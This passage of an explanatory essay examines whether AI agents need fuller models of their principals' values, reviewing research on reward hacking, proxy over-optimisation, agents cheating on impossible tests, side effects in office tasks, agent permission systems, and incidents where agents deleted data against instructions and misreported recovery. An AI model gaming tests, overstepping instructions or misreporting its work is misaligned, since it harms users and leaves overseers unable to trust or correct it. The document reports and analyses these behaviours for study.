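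Two of the other failures are debatable. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restriction low. It did worse only because the true reward counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the glucose simulator, larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network's treatment.

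In *Riverraid*, the penalty for shooting did no harm, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anyone.

### Finer control, better information and longer training

Larger networks aren't always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the quality of the agent's information and the precision of its actions.

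In *Riverraid*, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had done no harm under the same reward, so whether capability hurts can depend on how one measures capability. In the COVID simulator, more random testing gave the agent better information about the epidemic, but its true reward fell slightly while its proxy reward stayed about the same.

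The experiment on precision comes closest to testing wider options alone. The researchers kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration in the traffic simulator to the nearest multiple of a number ε. Halving ε adds options without removing any. For example, reducing ε from 1 to 0.5 lets the agent choose 0.5 and 1.5 as well as 0, 1 and 2. As ε decreased, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

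This is direct evidence for "more options, more problems", though it comes from a single simulator. The agent also gained almost nothing by its own measure from the behaviour that was worse for the principal, much like the content recommender in its last step.

None of these tests required the principal to have more values as the agent grew stronger. The slip-road reward left out journey time at every network size, but only the large networks performed unacceptably without it. A larger agent therefore needed a fuller value model, though journey time may have been the only attribute it needed to add.

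A proxy's past record also gave little warning, because most proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward even in the behaviour of fully trained agents that were exploiting them. The researchers therefore tried a safeguard that needs no extra information about values. It compares a new agent's actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller agent and raises an alarm if they differ too much. For each flaw, the best of three detectors scored between 71% and 89%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. But no detector was best for every flaw, and each scored below 60% at least once.

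### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, rather than write a reward by hand. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this second stage of training goes too far.

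Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the principal and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

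With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For the best of n answers it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from its original behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For the best of n answers, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and return to its starting value at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. The researchers settled on the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

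Searching more widely, by choosing from more answers, eventually hurt, but using a larger language model did not make matters worse. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that extra size only helps a model imitate the human demonstrations it has already learned from. They tested only two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

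Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons brought higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Larger proxies were also more robust to optimisation with the same number of comparisons. A principal can therefore get a more robust value model either by answering more questions or by training a better learner on the same answers.

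Their formula suggests that fresh feedback would help as well. If the principal's new judgements go into k successive reward models, each of which guides an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score rises by

βd log k.

Two rounds would add about 0.7βd and ten rounds about 2.3βd, so each further round adds less. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a simple proxy can be good enough if the principal keeps replacing it. Gao and colleagues derived the gain by assuming that α and β stay constant across rounds, and left testing this to later work.

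The researchers also tried a generic limit, penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this did less well. For a given distance moved, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. They add that a reward model is not a person. Their systems were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the formulas may fail for stronger ones.

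*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. In its experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple cues such as an answer's length, which is one way a weaker system can exploit a flawed proxy more than a stronger one.

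Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote classic safety puzzles as text. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score for what its designers wanted. Without any special training, language models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden score, and some behaved safely only because they had misunderstood the puzzle. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to competent models quickly finding a strategy that earns high visible reward and settling on it before they discover a safer one.

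### Tests that can only be passed by cheating

Programming agents can often see the tests their code must pass, so they may be able to satisfy them without doing the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by altering tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct count of certain integers is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent can pass only by disobeying the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

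GPT-5, the best performer tested, cheated on 76% of large software tasks when the researchers had changed one expected result, and on 54% when they had instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed result. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

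The researchers also varied what the agents could do. On the large tasks, a fuller set of tools made agents better at both honest work and cheating. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised their average pass rate on unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made honest work worse. A milder limit, which let agents read the tests but not change them, preserved honest work and stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing the tests, its usual way of cheating. Other methods still worked, a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so a single value could match two different answers.

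Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short puzzles. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest were to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the original puzzles did not change significantly.

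The strict version essentially adds one preference, that the specification matters more than the tests. Under the loose version, the agent is supposed to satisfy both, so one that cheats to pass the tests is arguably still following half of its instructions. Stating the preference was nearly enough to stop GPT-5 from cheating, but o3 still cheated a third of the time with the same instructions. This seems to be more a failure to act on information about the principal than a lack of that information.

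On the large tasks, strict instructions only reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%. But the agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, even after finding a faulty test. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For some models, then, being able to hand back a problem reduced cheating more than a better description of what the principal wanted.

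Agents can also learn options from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that a check had accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%).

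Between these conditions, the agents learned that a particular option existed, and probably also inferred that using it was normal, but the models did not become more capable. The experiments with labels suggest that approval explains only part of the effect. An agent can therefore gain options and behave worse without any improvement in the underlying model.

### Capability or training?

Capability does not seem to be the main cause of cheating, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives little sign that the strongest models cheat most. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheated while doing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte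 file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. The table shows some of the results.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
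| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The individual figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain. But sampling error can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

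Newer models from the same developer also tend to cheat less. The rate fell by about 10 points from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models are usually more capable, so the rate should have risen if greater capability simply led to more cheating. But developers changed their training methods at the same time, and Flash models are built for speed rather than maximum ability, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of capability and training.

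Findings on agents that overstep the boundaries of a test are also mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend with capability, and AISI thinks that training shapes much of the behaviour. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a newer model exceeded its limits more often than its predecessors.

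Other evidence shows that training can improve models or make them worse. Booth (2026) reports in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* on a promising technique that discourages models from cheating by changing how developers train them. Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Çağatan and Zhao made models worse by training them directly on a flawed reward.

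Commercial models differ in both size and training. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need models of several sizes with identical training, and models of one size with different training. Pan and colleagues came close to the first arrangement and found that size sometimes hurt, while Gao and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. Most plausibly, capability determines which shortcuts an agent can find, and training strongly influences whether it takes them.

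A low cheating rate also doesn't show how much a model knows about its principal. GPT-6.2 Astra may have a detailed idea of what users want, or it may just have a strong tendency to stay within its instructions. The test can't distinguish these explanations, though the first would suggest that the model needs a large value model and the second that it needs only a small one.

### Limiting side effects without a list of values

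Some experiments limit an agent's effects without describing what the principal cares about. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), earlier researchers penalised agents for making some states of the world unreachable, or had them learn which actions are irreversible from the order in which events usually happen.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its task, the agent gets an auxiliary goal that has nothing to do with the principal's wishes and may be random. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue this goal after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. Its reward is then

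task reward − λ |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|,

where Q measures how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal and λ sets the size of the penalty. Destroying part of the world usually changes what an agent could achieve there, even if the goal is arbitrary, so the penalty discourages destruction in general.

In 2020 the researchers tested this in SafeLife, a collection of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live, spread and die by simple rules. An agent might be asked to create or remove certain patterns, while a separate score measures its damage to other patterns. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

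The principal did not have to say which patterns mattered, so this is good evidence that a limit can sometimes replace a long list of values. But the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so it suits worlds where people mostly want things left as they are. Someone also still has to choose λ. The result doesn't show that the same penalty would restrain a much stronger agent in a world where harmful changes can be small.

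Language-model agents that do office work face a messier version of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks that involved email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed which changes each request authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as instructed but also comment on a related internal ticket. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

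Side effects were about twice as common in tasks with linked records (21% to 22%) as in other tasks (9% to 11%). Examples of linked records are a recurring meeting and an incident that appears in both an email and a ticket. An agent can change more things when records are linked, which may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

Almost a quarter of the tasks were ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The agents were explicitly told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Ambiguous tasks produced more than half of all the runs with side effects. The agents guessed in 76.1% of ambiguous tasks that involved a series or thread, compared with 10.6% of those where the item stood alone.

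To handle this well, an agent needs to notice that two emails fit the request, but it doesn't need to know which one the user prefers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained several versions of a small agent, and none learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. It cites earlier work that attributes this kind of failure to the way language models learn, which rewards them for filling in whatever comes next, including a missing detail. Other work it cites suggests that models need examples of good questions as well as penalties for bad guesses.

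In the office tests, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 had side effects in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. GPT-5.4 also had side effects less often than its smaller version (17.4%), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.5%) compared with Gemini 3 Flash (12.4%). Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 had them about equally often. In these three comparisons within model families, then, the more capable model didn't cause more side effects. However, the figures count unauthorised changes, some of which may have been harmless or even welcome.

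### Counting preferences instead of damage

Most of these experiments hold a flawed objective or a set of instructions fixed, vary the agent or its options, and measure the damage. If the damage grows, the old value model is no longer sufficient. But this result doesn't show how many preferences the principal needs to add, or whether the next gain in capability would require still more.

A more direct experiment would use a simulated principal whose preferences over, say, 50 attributes the researchers fully know. They would give an agent a small set of options, then add more in steps without removing any. At each step, they would find the least information about the principal's preferences that the agent needs to keep its choices within a fixed tolerance of the best available. They would separately measure the number of attributes, the precision of their weights and the number of answers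 the principal gives.

The researchers would also need to vary how well the agent predicts results while keeping its options the same. They would repeat the experiments with all the information given in advance, with the agent able to ask questions as it goes, and with a restricted action space. If value models must grow with capability, the amount of information the agent needs should keep rising in all three cases. If Christiano and Shah are right, it should level off once the agent can ask good questions, even as the set of plans keeps growing.

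The result would depend heavily on where the new options come from. If researchers invent plans to expose missing values, as Yudkowsky does in his examples, they will find that the agent needs to know more values, but they will find the reverse if they mostly add plans that resemble the old ones. A fair test would use the plans that stronger agents come up with when they do real tasks.

Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Gao and colleagues varied both the number of comparisons and the strength of optimisation, so their method could estimate how many comparisons are needed to keep the gold score above a chosen level. But one comparison can involve many attributes, and a small reward model may go wrong for reasons unrelated to missing information. Zhang and colleagues counted the questions their robot asked as they added carpets to its simulated office, though every feature was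 simple and known in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. This tests whether a warning also works against exploits its writer didn't foresee, which is close to testing whether a short value model can cover a long list of plans.

A simulated principal would also make the agent's job easier than it is in practice, because it would have access to all 50 of its attributes and answer every question correctly. Bond and colleagues found that real people overlook many of their own objectives.

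## Agents in everyday use

If you ask a chatbot to apologise to a customer for a late delivery, its draft might offer a 20% refund. You never give refunds, so you delete that sentence in a few seconds and send the rest. An agent with access to your email account could have sent the message itself, and you would then have to pay the refund or disappoint the customer again. Neither program was given your refund policy, but a wrong guess does more harm once the message has been sent, so your preference becomes relevant to what the agent should write.

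Other powers bring in other preferences, as in these examples.

| The program can | Preferences that begin to matter |
|---|---|
| Draft an email | Tone, length, what to include |
| Send it | Who sees it, when, and what it commits the sender to |
| Spend money | Budget, choice of seller, dislike of subscriptions |
| Change files | Which files are irreplaceable, and who else uses them |

This list of questions grows as the agent gets more access, even if the underlying model stays the same. Whether the agent itself has to know the answers depends on whether a person still checks the action. Companies that sell personal agents have kept that check for some actions and dropped it for others.

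### What personal agents may do alone

In September 2026, OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes as "built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). A dot starts with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns how they like to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

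A new dot can use only its own computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees reports that his dot asked for access to other tools as his tasks required them, and that the requests felt natural and didn't annoy him. He could connect it to only one Mac at a time, and had to authorise each Mac from the machine itself. He would prefer a setup like that of Muse, Meta's competing agent, which can join a user's private network as a separate member. That would be more convenient, but it would also give the agent access to more machines.

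OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four permission levels for connected apps. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read without asking, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out every action it supports. An action, such as sending a message, deleting a file or making a purchase, may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

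To apply these criteria, the software needs information about what an action does, but not about the particular user. The same four levels can cover a calendar and a bank account, so adding apps need not mean adding rules. This supports the view that limits can substitute for a detailed model of the user's values. But the categories are coarse. A birthday greeting and a confidential price list are both messages, so a user who wants the agent to send greetings freely needs another way to protect the price list.

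Finer categories mean more work for the user. The French company Mistral separates functions that only read data from those that create, change, delete or send it, and lets users choose which functions can run without approval. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* notes that a connection to one app, the project tracker Linear, offers dozens of functions. Someone who connected twenty such apps would have hundreds of settings to choose.

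Developers let users write rules in ordinary language and use software to determine when an agent must ask before acting. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes Auto Review, a feature, on by default, that either allows each action or makes the agent ask first. Users can add their own rules, but these can't override the built-in safety checks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules for dots and a separate check before they act.

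Automatic review, like Christiano's pseudo-genie, predicts the answers to many questions instead of asking them, so when a prediction is wrong, the question may never be asked. OpenAI warns that its automatic review of requests for extra access can make mistakes. It warns more strongly about lost and leaked data under the alternative, full access, which lets ChatGPT edit any file on a computer without approval.

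### How much one approval covers

ChatGPT Wallet lets dots make purchases. The user sees the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI promises this kind of security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The agent doesn't have to know whether the principal would mind paying $80 for a kettle, because the principal sees the price before paying.

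According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), once the user has approved a saved login, the dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A person who approves a login so the dot can look up one order has also given it access to whatever else the account can do. Other checks may still stop a particular action, but the login doesn't record which actions the person had in mind.

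Approvals can also come too late. When Grok Bot starts work without its user present, such as a scheduled routine, a request for approval expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run, according to xAI. Waiting is a sensible default for a refund request, but not for a server that is running out of disk space. The expired request may also offer a button that allows the same action in future, so a user who mainly wants to clear the notification can end up granting a standing permission. xAI tells users not to approve an action if they can't identify its target or effect.

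Users may not keep approving every purchase an agent makes. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases. An agent that buys without approval will need to know whether its user would spend $80 on a kettle, or at least have a spending limit.

The change from answering requests to looking for work may matter more. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". A dot is supposed to find ways to help before anyone asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

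The user can judge that request for approval in seconds. But the agent had already decided that the user would welcome having their purchases tracked, and that $300 was worth an interruption. A narrower instruction would have settled both questions by saying what to look for. Without one, the agent needs some idea of what the user counts as help, and the user's approval comes too late to provide it.

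### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, which writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer, and agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before many kinds of action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything.

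New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval at each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is the work that follows one user message. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. This saves effort, but users can then catch a bad action only once it has started, which doesn't help if the action can't be undone.

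Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. In a sample of about 500,000 sessions, it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

Some of this is probably evidence that harder tasks require more information about preferences, but Anthropic also classified the reasons for the stops.

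| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent could learn what the user wants by offering a choice, clarifying a request or seeking approval, and these account for 59% of stops. Another 33% concerned test results or access, which have little to do with values. Even a choice between approaches may depend on a technical fact rather than a preference, such as when the user knows that one of them won't work on the company's servers. The published shares combine all tasks, so it's unclear from them which kind of question became more common as tasks got harder.

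A complex task also contains more separate decisions. An agent that builds a website has more to ask about than one that corrects a spelling mistake, even if each decision depends on only one or two preferences. This fits De Lara's result on separate decisions, but it doesn't show that a more capable agent needs more information for the same task.

According to Anthropic's records of its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If greater ability had mainly created new questions about what people wanted, interventions should have risen. But the staff were also learning to write better instructions, and people who trust an agent may step in less even if they haven't told it more about what they want.

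Anthropic warns against reading too much into the stops. Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones, and features such as a mode for planning before acting also affect how often it stops. An agent may also guess instead of asking, as many did in the office tests, and this kind of data would not show that.

Supervision followed a different pattern for agents that other companies built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest goals but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because complex jobs have too many steps for someone to approve each one. Most actions were low-risk, and Claude, which classified them, judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. For now, agents mostly work where a wrong guess is easy to correct, so their record is a poor guide to how much they would need to know of their principal's values where mistakes are harder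 to correct.

### Values that a chatbot expresses

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) counted values directly. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210. They then used a language model to pick out the values Claude expressed in its answers, and found 3,307 different ones.

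A few values were very common, while thousands of others were rare. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. The researchers sorted all the values into five broad groups. Two of these, practical values (getting things done) and epistemic values (handling knowledge well), together made up more than half of the total.

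The rarer values were often specific to particular tasks. Claude emphasised healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, historical accuracy when asked about controversial events, and human agency when discussing the ethics of technology. This suggests that a core of common values serves most requests, while many others matter only in certain kinds of work. An agent that takes on new kinds of work would then need to draw on more of these values, but one that gets better at the same work might not.

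But the study counted the values a model expressed, not the preferences that decided an outcome. Claude might mention thoroughness in an answer that would have been the same if it had not valued thoroughness. A preference can also decide an outcome without being mentioned, as when an assistant leaves a former spouse off a guest list. To find the preferences that decide outcomes, the researchers would have had to change what a user wanted and check whether a different answer became best.

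The count of 3,307 also depends on how finely one divides values. Clarity and transparency overlap, for example, and merging similar labels would give a much smaller number. The values also weren't necessarily the users' own, although Claude often repeated or supported values that users had expressed. The study can't establish how large a value model an agent needs, but it casts doubt on whether five or ten general values would be enough for every kind of work.

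### Developers' rules for what users leave unsaid

The companies that train these models also publish rules for how the models should act when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, has included a section on agents since September 2025. Under that section, a model may act only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, which data and tools it may use, and when it must stop for approval. The scope must also have a time limit or a similar condition, after which the model has to stop or get the scope confirmed again.

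The Model Spec handles side effects separately. It compares the model to a conscientious employee, who would try to keep side effects small, make sure the people in charge would accept them, and report any that matter. If the model is unsure, it should check with the user or make the action reversible, for example by copying a file before changing it.

Making a backup is an easy substitute for knowing what the principal values. An agent that copies a folder before reorganising it doesn't need to know whether the folder contains old receipts or the only photographs of someone's grandmother. A backup doesn't help, however, with emails that other people have already read.

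Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, relies more on judgement. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a person immediately wants, the purpose behind the request, and "background desiderata", which are standards an answer should meet even though the person didn't mention them and might not think to if asked. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. They do want the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.

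The constitution says that stopping to ask can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude keep working while it waits, or make choices that people can easily reverse. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. This is an informal version of the value-of-information rule, in which the decision to pause depends mainly on the size of the possible loss.

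Both documents call for a model to know a great deal about what people in general want, and to combine that knowledge with limits and questions. Under this approach, instructions alone are not enough, but an agent doesn't need a full account of its principal's values. However, the documents describe what developers want, and in the accidents below, agents did things nobody wanted.

### Three accidents

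In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes to the code and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

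Lemkin had stated the relevant preference several times, so the agent had the information but acted against it. This is the gap between knowing and acting that Yudkowsky described. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and by working on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss, neither of which taught the agent more about what its users value.

In the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. On Gupta's computer, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so the agent gave one file after another the same name, and each overwrote the one before.

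Gupta hadn't told the agent that he wanted to keep the contents of his files, but it was trying to preserve them anyway. It lost them because it was wrong about what its commands would do. Checking that the new folder existed would have corrected that prediction and prevented the loss, with no change to the agent's model of Gupta's values.

In the third case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive and told it not to act until she approved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that gives language models access to a person's computer and accounts. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room. The condensed record left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.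 Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer and shut it down.

Yue had told the agent about the preference, so its model of Yue's values was sufficient at first, but it had lost the preference by the time it started deleting. The accident also shows that greater reach can matter even when no new value is involved, since the larger inbox exposed a fault that had not appeared with the small one. A permission setting outside the conversation would have survived the condensing, which is a good reason to enforce such limits in software instead of trusting the model to remember them.

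A longer list of Lemkin's, Gupta's or Yue's values would probably not have prevented any of the three accidents. The agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because its plan worked. Even in that case, a language model would almost certainly have predicted, if asked, that the other people would object.

Reports of accidents are a biased sample, though. A deleted database is obvious within minutes and makes a good story, but someone whose agent chose a cheaper taxi by giving away their location history may never find out. Harms that come from a missing attribute are therefore the least likely to reach the news. Nobody knows how many similar tasks went well, or how often human assistants with the same access would have caused as much damage.

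The agents in these accidents were also much weaker than those the argument for growing value models is about. They failed at tasks their users could do easily, and the users recognised the damage as soon as they saw it, which may not be true of the plans that worry Yudkowsky. Dots run on a far stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, but anyone can still check a request for a $300 refund.
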